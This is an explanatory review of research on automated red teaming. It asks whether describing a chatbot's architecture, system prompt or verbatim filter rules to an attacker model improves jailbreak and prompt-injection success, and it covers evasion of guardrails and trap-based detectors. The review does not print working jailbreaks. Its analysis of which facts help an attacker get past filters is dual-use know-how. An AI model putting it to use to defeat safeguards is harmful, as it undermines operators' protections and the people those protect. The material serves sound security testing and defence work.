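# Does describing a chatbot's architecture to an attacker model produce better jailbreaks?

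## What is being compared

Automated red teaming uses one language model to search for inputs that make another break its rules. Companies do this before they release a chatbot so they can fix what they find, and outsiders can run the same kind of software against a chatbot already in service. The model that writes the inputs is the *attacker model*. The *target* is the whole chatbot under test, which consists of a language model and the instructions, filters, document search and software tools its operator has added. The operator knows how all of this is arranged, and outsiders can learn or guess part of it, so anyone setting up a test has to choose what to tell the attacker model beforehand. The attacker model can get only its task, or it can also get an *architecture description*, which explains how this particular target works: which model answers, which filters surround that model, and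 what rules and jobs the target has.

Measuring whether the text helps takes two runs of the same attacker model against the same target. Both runs use the same *goals* (a goal is one forbidden outcome that the attacker should bring about) and the same *attempt budget*, the number of queries the attacker may spend on each goal. In one run the attacker model has the description, which makes it an *informed attacker*. In the other it does not, and is a *generic attacker*. If the attack success rate is the share of goals on which an attack succeeds, the quantity of interest is

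description gain = success rate of the informed attacker − success rate of the generic attacker.

If the informed attacker achieves 30 of 100 goals and the generic one achieves 22, the gain is 8 percentage points. The gain can also be negative, since a description may lead the attacker model to target the wrong weakness.

The evidence so far suggests that attackers gain from knowing the exact wording of a filter's rules, and gives little reason to expect much gain from knowing the name of the underlying model. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a filter that Uber developed for its customer-facing chatbots. Attackers that had the filter's list of permitted requests, word for word, did best. Knowing the exact model added nothing once an attacker knew that there was a filter. The filter still blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable attacker model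 when that model had the list, and at least 90% in all other conditions. These figures are bounds, so they do not give the size of the gain. The experiment also does not show how much a description helps an attacker that knows nothing about the system, because even the least informed attacker knew the general architecture.

### The parts of a target

Suppose a customer of a ride-hailing company types a complaint about a double charge. The app may attach context, such as the state of the account. An input filter, or *guardrail*, then decides whether the chatbot should handle the message. In the system that Pal and colleagues describe, this filter is itself a language model. It compares the message with a list of requests the chatbot is meant to handle and outputs a single token, allow or block.

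A message that passes goes to the main model along with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the customer. These instructions might set the tone, name the company and cap refunds. The model may search the company's help pages (retrieval) and call tools, for instance to look up the trip, sometimes over several rounds, before it produces an answer. Before the customer sees anything, an output filter checks the answer for harmful content, confidential information or promises the chatbot cannot keep.

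*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes six places for a chatbot's defences: the model's training, an input guard, a step that rewrites the user's message, intervention while the model generates, a step that revises the answer, and an output guard. A customer who gets a polite refusal often cannot tell which of these produced it.

A jailbreak's success can depend heavily on the chatbot's system prompt as well as its model, so a description that gives only the model's name can leave out something important. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) held the model and the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary instructions that gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. Against Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded on 2% of requests in the default configuration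 and on 58% under one of these prompts. Changing the system prompt could also make an attack less effective, and the success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. Plain harmful requests, with no attack around them, failed under every prompt. These are small, older open models, and results for recent commercial ones may vary less.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a chatbot to do something its designer or operator has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone other than the user and hides instructions in content that the target reads while working for that user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack violates, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The attacker in *AutoRedClaw*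 (2026), a system for red-teaming software agents, uses only prompt injection, because it can act through emails, web pages, files and add-on skills but cannot type a message to the agent directly.

Luo and Han, however, follow the security foundation OWASP and treat jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate how an attack enters from what it is meant to achieve. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy, so an injection that merely diverts the agent from its authorised task does not qualify.

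I think the value of a description depends mainly on how the attack reaches the chatbot, or at least that the route changes which facts are useful. A jailbreaker's text has to pass the input filter, whereas an injected instruction may enter after the filter, in a retrieved document.

 The two filters that Pal and colleagues tested check the customer's message and the final answer, and nothing in between.

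The forbidden outcome also need not be dangerous. *Persona Guardrail* gives the example of a ride-booking assistant that offers medical advice, which breaks the operator's rules even if the advice is harmless. Such cases can be harder to catch than open attacks. When Pal and colleagues gave the filter only a generic description of the chatbot's job, it caught 92.6% of adversarial messages but only 57.3% of those that were merely out of scope. An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing which goals were tested.

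### The attack loop

Most automated attackers of this kind follow a pattern called PAIR, which *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes. Given a goal, the attacker model drafts a prompt, the target replies, and a *judge* (a person, a program or, as in PAIR, another model) scores the prompt and reply together. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker model, which drafts a new prompt. This repeats until a jailbreak succeeds or the process reaches a set limit.

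The attacker model keeps the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt without that history. Chao and colleagues ran 30 attacker conversations per goal, each with at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. On 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 48% against the GPT-4 of the time, 73% against Gemini Pro, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Compared with the majority vote of three experts, the judge missed 47% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies. A miss lowers the reported success rate and also leads the attacker model to revise a prompt that had worked.

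Luo and Han give more recent figures for TAP, a related method that explores several branches of prompts and prunes the weak ones. With 80 queries per goal, TAP succeeded on 36% of goals against GPT-4o and 17% against Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the plain request with the same number of queries succeeded on 11% and 9%. Against Vicuna, an old and weakly defended model, repetition did better than TAP, 98% to 75%. So part of an attacker's apparent skill can come from the number of tries.

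According to Chao and colleagues, the PAIR attacker starts with the goal, a general style of persuasion, a response format and some examples with explanations. None of this describes how the particular target works. All information specific to the target comes from its replies and the scores.

### Description, feedback and internal access

Papers often use the word "access" for three different things an attacker can have. A *description* is text that the attacker holds before its first attempt. It uses no queries, but it may be wrong or out of date. *Feedback* is what the attacker receives after an attempt, such as a reply, a score, a block notice or a trace of the steps that the target executed. Getting it uses up part of the attempt budget, but it reflects what this target did. *Internal access* means access to the model's weights, its gradients (which show how a small change to the input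 would shift the output) or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. An attacker can use these to calculate how to improve a prompt. GCG, the gradient-based method that Chao and colleagues used for comparison, needs no verbal explanation of the target.

An attacker can have a description of the target, feedback from it and practice queries in any combination, and scales of attacker knowledge tend to mix them. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial filter that answers preset questions about a message with probabilities. The attacker at level K0 sees only the filter's decision, which is feedback. At K1 it knows the template of the questions, which is a description. At K2 it buys its own access to Jev and optimises attacks offline, which gives it many practice queries. If a K2 attacker beats a K0 attacker, that comparison alone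 cannot show how much of the advantage came from knowing the questions.

Papers use the older labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" inconsistently, so the labels do not settle what is being compared. Roughly, a black-box attacker has only inputs and outputs, a white-box attacker has the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, gives token probabilities as its example of grey-box access, and Park and colleagues use the term the same way. Nasr and colleagues treat access to token probabilities as one of two variants of black-box access, while Luo and Han's black-box attacker is not allowed to see them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses grey-box for different cases, such as compromised insiders with limited authority.

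There is no settled label for an attacker who has a description of the chatbot's architecture. Pal and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, but one who knows what the chatbot is for and how it should behave. Mia and colleagues class "defense information" as white-box, along with model internals, so one leaked paragraph about a filter could turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one. The word "architecture" can also mislead, because when Nasr and colleagues list it among the things a white-box attacker knows, they mean the design of the neural network, not the arrangement of filters and tools around it.

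### A ladder of descriptions

It is more useful to classify attackers by what they know about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) proposes three classes. Its defence inserts punctuation at chosen points in the user's message before it reaches the model, to disrupt the precise structure on which many jailbreaks depend. A *defence-unaware* attacker does not know that a defence exists and writes prompts for the undefended model. A *defence-aware* attacker knows that something alters the prompt but does not know the rule. A *rule-aware* attacker knows the rule and can optimise its prompts against the defended system.

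For a chatbot with many parts, a finer scale helps. The examples continue the case of the ride-hailing company.

| What the attacker model is told | Example | Attackers in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the target | Only the goal | Defence-unaware (Reš and colleagues); PAIR (Chao and colleagues) |
| Purpose | The chatbot handles trips, fares and refunds | The assumed malicious customer (Pal and colleagues) |
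| General architecture | Filters check messages and answers; the model can look up trips | Lowest tier tested (Pal and colleagues); close to defence-aware (Reš and colleagues) |
| Model identity | The name and version of the model | Middle tier, together with the prompt's structure (Pal and colleagues) |
| System prompt or policy text | The standing instructions, including the refund cap | Withheld from the assumed malicious customer (Pal and colleagues) |
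| Verbatim filter rules | The exact list of requests that the filter lets through | Highest tier tested (Pal and colleagues); K1 (Li and colleagues); part of rule-aware (Reš and colleagues) |

The levels are ordered by how much detail they give about the rules, not necessarily by how useful they are. A level also doesn't always include the ones below it. An attacker can know the model's name without knowing about any filter, while someone who has the filter's rules at least knows that a filter exists. Experiments also combine levels, as the middle tier at Uber did with the model and the structure of its prompt, and they can then measure only the gain from the whole combination.

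Reš and colleagues tested only the defence-unaware attacker. They applied 22 types of attack, fixed in advance, to 33 open models, and the share of replies that scored 8 or more out of 10 for compliance with the harmful request fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. They call the defence-aware attacker realistic but did not test it separately, and they claim no robustness against the rule-aware attacker. This gap is serious because Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Testing a rule-aware attacker alone would not show how much a description helps, though, because that attacker both knows the rule and can optimise against the defended system. Measuring the rule's contribution would also require an attacker that can optimise in the same way but does not know the rule.

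How easily an attacker can reach the highest level of knowledge depends on the product. Pal and colleagues consider the leak of a verbatim list a relatively low risk in practice. An attacker needs no leak for Jev, because the vendor publishes a recommended set of questions and the probability thresholds at which a message is reviewed or blocked. Li and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who has read them as the realistic default.

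## How a description can change an attacker model's search

An attacker with a limited number of queries has to choose which approaches to try, and in what order. An architecture description helps if it leads the attacker model to better choices, or if it helps the model work out why an attempt failed. It can also lead to worse choices, because a language model, unlike an ideal attacker, may not ignore a description that is no use. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the description gain is positive or negative.

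### How a description can help

A description can save queries by letting the attacker skip approaches that have almost no chance against the target. If the target uses AlcaTRAz, an attacker that knows about the inserted punctuation can rule out any attack that needs an exact structure before sending its first query. A generic attacker has to infer this from repeated failures.

A description can also improve the first attempt. An attacker model told that the chatbot handles trips, fares and refunds can start with a message that resembles a customer's question about a trip, which a filter for off-topic messages is less likely to block. This matters most when attempts are limited, for instance because the operator suspends accounts after a few blocked messages.

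A description of the components can help the attacker find where most of its attempts fail. Suppose 20% of its messages pass the input filter, the main model complies with half of those, and 80% of the resulting answers pass the output filter. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. Perfecting the attack against the output filter could raise this only to 10%, while perfecting it against the input filter could raise it to 40%. A generic attacker that sees only refusals cannot identify which filter to work on.

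Finding the weakest component helps the attacker only if the attack can avoid the strong ones. If a message has to pass three checks in a row, one weak check makes little difference. It is more useful to find a route or a goal that only the weak check covers. For example, if the refund cap appears in the system prompt and neither filter looks for refunds, an attacker with this information can concentrate on the main model and doesn't have to hide the refund request from the filters.

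Finally, a description may help the attacker interpret refusals. If the input filter refused a message, the attacker can change how the message looks, whereas if the main model refused it, the attacker can change the request or the reason for it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that such information is useful. Its guardrail checks each action a software agent proposes, and the attacker can read the guardrail's messages. Attacks succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios when every block came with the same fixed message, and in 39.3% when each block came with an explanation. An explanation can reveal the condition the action failed to meet, which the attacker can then try to fake.

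Some of those nine points may have another cause, because attack success also rose, from 1.2% to 2.7%, in a test with prewritten attacks that could not respond to the messages. Explanations also need not help attackers this much. After practicing against an adaptive attacker to learn what to block and what to disclose, the guardrail still explained its blocks, and attacks succeeded in 31.1% of scenarios. These explanations are feedback, and Man and colleagues did not test whether a description of the guardrail would have helped an attacker get more out of the fixed message.

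### What an ideal attacker gains

Suppose that an attacker has one attempt against a target *t*, which is one of several possible targets, and that it can choose among approaches *a*. Let p(a,t) be the chance that approach *a* works on target *t*. The value of knowing the target is

V = E_t[max_a p(a,t)] − max_a E_t[p(a,t)]

where E_t is the average over the possible targets, weighted by how likely each one is. An attacker that knows the target can pick the best approach for it, and this gives E_t[max_a p(a,t)] on average. An attacker that does not know has to pick a single approach for all the targets, and the best it can do is max_a E_t[p(a,t)].

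V cannot be negative, because the informed attacker can always pick the approach the uninformed attacker would have picked, and so does at least as well on each target. V is zero when the same approach is best on every target. An accurate description is therefore worthless if it only distinguishes between targets that the attacker should treat the same way. This may be why the attackers in Uber's experiment gained nothing from knowing the exact model.

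An invented example shows how the value depends on the attempt budget. Targets A and B are equally likely, and attempts are independent. Approach x works 30% of the time on A and 5% on B, while approach y works 10% of the time on A and 20% on B. With one attempt, the informed attacker uses x on A and y on B, and succeeds (30% + 20%) / 2 = 25% of the time. The generic attacker does best with x, which succeeds (30% + 5%) / 2 = 17.5% of the time. V is therefore 7.5 percentage points.

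With ten attempts, the informed attacker repeats the right approach. It fails all ten times with probability 0.7¹⁰ on A and 0.8¹⁰ on B, so it succeeds 93.2% of the time on average. The generic attacker does best to hedge, with four attempts at x and six at y. It then fails with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.9⁶ on A and 0.95⁴ × 0.8⁶ on B, and succeeds 82.9% of the time. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

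| Attempts | Informed attacker | Generic attacker, best split | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 67.5% | 51.3% | 16.2 |
| 10 | 93.2% | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| 20 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 99.99% | 99.91% | 0.1 |

The gain more than doubles between one attempt and four, then shrinks until it is too small to measure. So two experiments with the same attacker and description can report very different gains because they allow different numbers of attempts. Counting the attempts that the description saves can be clearer. In this example, the informed attacker needs 9 attempts to pass a 90% success rate, and the generic attacker needs 14.

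The generic attacker cannot beat these figures by adapting. It learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and it stops at the first success, so any plan it could follow amounts to a list fixed in advance. Real replies carry more information, and if they let the generic attacker work out which target it faces, it catches up sooner and the gain is smaller.

The example also makes simplifications that could understate how long the gain lasts. It gives both approaches some chance of success on both targets, so an attacker that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If a description leads the attacker to a working approach it would never have tried otherwise, extra attempts need not close the gap. The example also treats attempts as independent, which real attempts are not. When an approach fails against a filter for a reason that does not change, the next ten versions of it will probably fail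 too.

The formula also assumes that the attacker knows p(a,t), and a language model at best has a vague idea of it. The measured gain therefore differs from V by the mistakes that each attacker makes:

measured gain = V + (generic attacker's shortfall) − (informed attacker's shortfall)

where a shortfall is the distance between an attacker's success rate and the best it could achieve with the knowledge it has. In the example, a generic attacker that uses y out of habit succeeds 15.0% of the time with one attempt. A description that leads it to the right choices then gains it 10 points, which is more than V. A model that uses x regardless of what it reads gains nothing. If the description makes the model's choices bad enough, the measured gain is negative even though V is positive.

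### How a description can hurt

A description can narrow an attacker model's search to the wrong component. If the description mentions an input filter prominently, the attacker model may use its whole budget trying to get past the filter, even when the refusals come from the main model. An attacker model without a description may vary its approaches more, so a bad guess does less harm. Even an accurate description can narrow the search this way if it is incomplete or detailed about a component that matters little.

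False descriptions make fixation much worse. Suppose that the attacker in the example mistakes A for B and B for A. With one attempt, it succeeds 7.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the generic attacker. With ten attempts, if it never changes its approach, it succeeds 52.6% of the time, compared with 82.9%. The gap grows from 10 points to about 30 because the generic attacker mixes approaches while the misinformed one keeps repeating the wrong one.

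A description can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. An attacker that has one attempt and always follows the description beats the generic attacker if the description identifies the right target more than about 57% of the time. An ideal attacker that knew the description's accuracy would ignore it below that threshold, which keeps V from going negative. A language model usually has no estimate of that accuracy and may treat the text in its prompt as true.

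Descriptions of commercial chatbots are probably often out of date. According to Pal and colleagues, companies frequently change the prompts, tools, document sources and capabilities of chatbots in production. Uber also keeps revising the filter's lists, using production traffic and newly discovered attacks. A list of permitted requests that is accurate when it leaks may therefore be partly wrong a few months later. The attacker could notice the mismatch from the replies if it has queries left and doesn't assume the description is correct.

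Even an accurate description takes up space in the prompt and competes with the goal and the history of attempts for the model's attention. The evidence for this comes from related tasks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break defences for image classifiers and gave them each defence's code. In early experiments, adding the paper explaining the defence did not improve the agents' results and sometimes made them worse. The researchers say the agents got stuck before the paper could have been useful, which would explain the lack of benefit but not the harm. The success rate also fell when a reasoning model reviewed the agent's work after every five actions and offered advice.

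Something similar seems to happen on the defending side. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, 2025) tried to make customer-service chatbots harder to manipulate by repeating the company's policy before each reply. Repeating only the passages relevant to the customer's request worked better than repeating the whole policy. If attacker models respond the same way, a short description of the relevant parts of a chatbot's architecture could help them more than complete documentation.

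A detailed description may also make the attacker model more likely to refuse, because the task then looks more like an attack on a real company's system. Attacker models can refuse often even without this effect; the ones Pal and colleagues used refused 17% to 71% of the time on first-turn attacks. Refusals could hide a real benefit. For example, if a description raised the success rate of the attacks the model does write from 30% to 40%, but also raised its refusal rate from 20% to 50%, overall success would fall from 24% to 20%. An operator who saw only the totals would conclude that the description was useless, even though it would help any attacker model that didn't refuse.

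In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by fine-tuning their attacker models to remove the refusals. The results then reflect how well a model attacks rather than how willing it is to attack, but the experiment no longer represents someone who has to use a commercial model with its safety training intact.

### The attacker's ability

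With refusals removed, Panfilov and colleagues could measure how much success depends on the attacker model's capability. They tested 22 attacker models against 29 targets, more than 600 pairs in all, with 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each. The attacks included PAIR and TAP. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For most targets, success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models were harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety tuning.

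This study did not vary what the attackers knew about the targets, so it did not measure the gain from a description. It does show that the starting success rate can range from very low to very high depending on the attacker and target, which limits how much a description can add. If a description always doubled the odds of success, an attacker that starts at 50% would reach 66.7%, but one that starts at 2% would reach only 3.9%, and one that starts at 95% would reach 97.4%. A test with a weak attacker against a strong target could therefore easily find no gain, and that result would be little evidence of what a stronger attacker would do with the same text.

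It is unclear whether more capable attacker models should gain more from a description, because they are better both at using it and at guessing what it would have contained. Panfilov and colleagues also found that attack success was more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than to scores in science and engineering. If these attacks work mainly by persuasion, technical facts about the target may add little, however capable the attacker is.

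The airline test by Nakash and colleagues allows a rough comparison between attacker models. Their attack system, CRAFT, uses the airline's policy to plan how to get a forbidden request past a customer-service chatbot. The test compares CRAFT with a naive simulated customer who makes the same request without the policy or a plan. Each of five models played the attacker against each of five chatbots, and the table gives average success rates per attempt.

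| Attacker model | With CRAFT | Naive customer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 44.7% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 65.7% | 54.0% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% | 41.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 50.2% | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 62.5% | 43.0% | 19.5 |

CRAFT adds planning as well as knowledge of the policy, so these differences are not description gains. Llama 3.3 also did all the policy analysis and planning, whichever model was the attacker, so the table shows how well each model carried out Llama's instructions. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, which would make sense if weaker models have trouble following a plan through a long conversation. The rest of the ordering follows no simple rule. Qwen, the best naive attacker, gained less than three of the others, but DeepSeek, the worst naive attacker, did not gain the most.

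The averages also combine very different results across targets. GPT-4o gained 27.5 points from CRAFT when it attacked another copy of GPT-4o, and 1.3 points when it attacked DeepSeek. Across all 25 pairs, the advantage ranged from zero to 33.7 points. With only 20 airline scenarios, run four times each, the differences between the top three models in the table are too small to interpret. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and those three is more convincing. Someone who tested only GPT-4o-mini would have concluded that knowing the policy and planning around it hardly matter.

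AutoAdvExBench shows how little an attacker may achieve even with complete information. Its defences protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause the classifier to mislabel them. The agent had each defence's code, could run it, and had unlimited attempts. It succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code is deliberately simple, but only 13% of the 51 implementations of defences from real research projects. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke more of the research defences (21%) but fewer of the course defences (54%).

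Carlini and colleagues divided the attack into four steps, which shows where the attempts failed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the form that the attack required. It could compute usable gradients for 22. A simple one-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack on 11. Most failures came before the agent launched any attack, in steps that required engineering more than an understanding of the idea behind the defence. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version, even though the code they were given was written for it. Adding a published attack paper to the prompt did not significantly improve success.

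These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that started from existing attack code and earlier results devised new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. The low success rates in AutoAdvExBench are therefore a poor guide to what current attackers can do with information about a defence. However, the agents in *Claudini* could test each idea and build on the scores, so their success does not show that a written description would have been enough.

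### A matched comparison from software testing

Software security offers a cleaner test of what an attacker gains from seeing how its target works. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents looked for one planted flaw in each of 20 small programs, ten of them web services. Every agent could interact with the running program, and in half of the runs it could also read the source code. The prompts, tools and budgets were otherwise the same. The agent had to name the flaw and demonstrate it, and an ordinary program rather than a language model checked the result.

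On the ten web services, agents with the source code demonstrated the flaw in about 88% of runs, compared with about 61% for agents without the code. The average gain was 27 points, but it varied widely between flaws. Agents succeeded every time on two of the ten flaws with or without the code, while on another, success rose from 40% to 100% with the code. On the ten programs that were not web services, the average success rate rose from about 5% to 46% with the code. Over all 20 programs, it rose from 32.7% to 67.0%.

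Knowing about a flaw was not always enough to exploit it. In 49 runs, agents with the source code identified the right kind of flaw but could not demonstrate it. All 49 involved programs that were not web services, and four of the ten flaws in those programs were never demonstrated by any agent. Giving credit for correct diagnoses would have shown a larger gain from the source code.

The study also suggests that extra attempts can partly replace information. David and Gervais compared a single agent with a group of three agents that worked separately on the same program and submitted their best result. Without the source code, the group demonstrated 20.0 percentage points more of the flaws than the single agent. With the code, its advantage was only 6.7 points. This fits the example with targets A and B, which suggests that a generic attacker with a larger budget can make up for missing information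 by trying more things.

The gain is probably smaller for chatbots. The source code of a small web service contains the flaw, so an agent that reads it carefully can find the faulty line, work out which input will trigger it, and expect the same result each time. The web services in this study had only 15 to 44 lines of code, so the agent also had very little to search through. A description of a chatbot's architecture is a summary that usually doesn't include the weakness. A chatbot refuses because of billions of numerical weights shaped by training, and an attacker can't use a description of its filters and system prompts to calculate which message will get a different response. The same message may also succeed once and fail the next time.

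The exact text of a filter's rules is probably a chatbot's closest equivalent to source code. An attacker can look for gaps in those rules much as an agent looks for a missing check in a program. This fits the finding that Uber's attackers did best when they had the verbatim list. But the filter that applies the list is itself a language model, so an attacker that finds a gap in the written rules still has to test whether prompts that use it get past the filter.

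## Attackers told about the target's defences

The Uber experiment is the closest to a direct test of whether describing a defence helps an attacker, because it varied what the attacker models knew about one filter. Pal and colleagues gave six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, three levels of knowledge, from the filter's general architecture up to the verbatim lists of permitted requests. An attacker whose first attempt failed got more turns.

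The lists helped attackers most, while knowing the exact model added nothing. The filter still blocked over 85% of the most capable attacker's attempts when that attacker had the lists, so they raised its success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The increase could have been much smaller, because the published figures fit a rise from 10% to 11% as well as a rise from 2% to 14%.

Other results in the paper suggest why the wording of the lists matters. Pal and colleagues wrote lists for four test chatbots and ran the filter on a fixed set of messages. With the first lists, it let through 16.7% of the out-of-scope messages. After they studied the filter's mistakes and tightened the wording, the same model let through 6.5%. An attacker who has the list can look for loose wording directly.

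Some of the four lists also worked better than others. Even after the rewording, the filter let through 14.4% of out-of-scope messages for the Slack assistant, compared with 1.6% for the banking assistant. How much an attacker gains from reading a list probably varies between chatbots too, but the appendix on the attacker experiment gives only the overall result.

A model's name is less obviously useful to an attacker model. Pal and colleagues don't specify whether "the exact underlying model" means the chatbot's model or the filter's. If it means the filter's, an attacker could download a copy and practise on it, because the filter runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights are public. Pal and colleagues mention no such practice in the appendix, so the result probably applies only to attackers that read the name and had to work out what to do with it.

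The description of the experiment is one paragraph long, with no table of results by level and no count of attacks. The testers built the filter themselves. They keep its production prompt secret but have published the test messages and the lists for the four test chatbots, so other researchers could build a similar filter and repeat the comparison.

The attacker models often refused, and the result is harder to interpret because the appendix doesn't report whether they refused more often when they had the lists. Claude Opus 4.8, later one of the six attackers, had already refused to write the hostile messages for the test set, and the researchers generated them from templates instead.

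### Traps that the attacker knows about

A second experiment with three levels of attacker knowledge, in *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026), tests a system that sets traps to protect software agents against prompt injection. The system adds three fake tools and five fake credentials to the agent's environment, and it keeps lists of approved values, such as the bank accounts that may receive transfers. It raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool, uses a fake credential or enters an unapproved value.

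Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks to get around these traps, assuming three levels of attacker knowledge. At the first level, attackers know only that some defence exists. At the second they know the names of the fake tools, and at the third they know everything about the three kinds of trap. Each attack ran three times in each of three languages on each of four target models, for a total of 1,728 planned runs. In the table, an attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, and it evaded detection if it succeeded without raising an alarm.

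| Target model | Runs | Successful attacks | Detected | Evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The results are broken down by model, not by level of knowledge, so they don't show whether full knowledge of the traps helped more than a vague suspicion. The experiment doesn't test attacker models either, because the researchers wrote every attack themselves. The levels may also overlap, since one published first-level example contains the name of a fake tool, which an attacker at that level isn't supposed to know.

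Rassul and Rashid report no evasions in 1,728 attempts on commercial models, but that total covers all four models, and only 858 of the attempts were on the two commercial ones. No attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded, so there was nothing for the system to miss. The claim therefore rests on 43 successful attacks against GPT-4o-mini. Many of these were repeats or translations of the same attack, so they were not independent. Even with 43 independent attacks, seeing no evasions would be compatible with a true evasion rate of about 7%.

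The paper's ordinary attacks, which were not written to avoid the traps, give a rough comparison. On GPT-4o-mini, the system detected 117 of the 129 that succeeded (90.7%) and all 43 of the attacks designed to evade it, so knowledge of the traps gave no visible advantage on this model. But the two sets of attacks differed in wording and goals, and the paper seems to count success in more than one way. For GPT-5-mini, it reports 125 successful attacks in one test and none in another of the same size.

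The seven evasions on the open models came from two gaps. Llama 3.3 sometimes wrote account numbers with spaces, so they didn't exactly match the list. This was an accident of the target's formatting, and an attacker could benefit from it without knowing about the defence. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials in a field that the system did not check. An attacker with a full description could aim for such a field, but the results don't show at which level of attack this happened.

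An attacker who knows about a trap also has to get the agent to avoid it. Some attacks warned the agent that a tool was a trap, and Rassul and Rashid report that agents still called the fake tools 87 times. But 87 is also the total for all the adaptive runs, including attacks that asked for a fake tool, so it probably overstates how often the warnings failed. The difficulty remains, though, because the attacker can only write text for the agent to read, and the agent may not act on it.

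### Knowledge combined with extra attempts

In a medical experiment, attackers that knew the defence did worse than an attacker that did not. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, studied systems that answer multiple-choice questions about patients. The attacker adds a passage to the patient's record and succeeds if the system switches to a particular wrong answer. The defence separates the patient's findings, such as test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses. It then checks whether any judgment in the record supports the system's answer. If so, it tests the judgments against the findings, removes those that fail and has the system answer again.

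The researchers used their knowledge of this defence to design three attacks, one for each of its main steps. Each had one attempt per case and succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. The other attacker was a language model that had no information about the defence but received the system's answer after each attempt and could rewrite its text up to five times. It succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

Knowledge may still have helped. The second attacker had more attempts, got feedback on each one, and started from a published attack, while the first relied on new text written by people. The paper's other results provide part of the missing comparison. The table gives success rates with the defence in place, first for a single model and then for MDAgents, a system in which several model instances can discuss a case.

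| Attacker | One attempt | Up to five rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | 6–9%; 4–9% | 29–35%; 27–31% |
| Knows the defence | 5–14%; 3–13% | Not tested |

The one-attempt figures in the top row are for the two published attacks that the language model started from. Feedback and rewriting raised their success by 22 to 26 points. The researchers did not test an attacker that both knew the defence and could rewrite its text, so the results don't show what knowing the defence adds for an attacker that learns from its attempts.

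The left column comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing the defence, and the difference there is small. The eight published attacks that Sakib and colleagues used without knowledge of the defence succeeded on a single attempt about 4% of the time on average. The three attacks designed against the defence averaged about 8%. But those three were also somewhat stronger without any defence, succeeding about 35% of the time, compared with about 28% for the published attacks.

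The choice of questions could explain much of the remaining difference. The published attacks ran on 591 questions, and the attacks designed against the defence ran on 100. In another test on 100 questions, two of the published attacks averaged 12% against the single model and 10% against MDAgents. On the full set, the same two averaged about 7% against each. If the attacks designed against the defence ran on those same 100 questions, they had easier targets, and the advantage of knowing the defence may be close to zero.

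The three designed attacks also had different success rates. The attack on the step that decides whether to check the record succeeded most often, in 13% to 14% of cases. The attack on the checking step succeeded in 6% to 7%, even though most of the ordinary attacks that got through did so because this step accepted them. An attacker therefore can't tell from a list of the steps which one to target, and the step that fails most often against ordinary attacks may be a poor choice for a designed attack.

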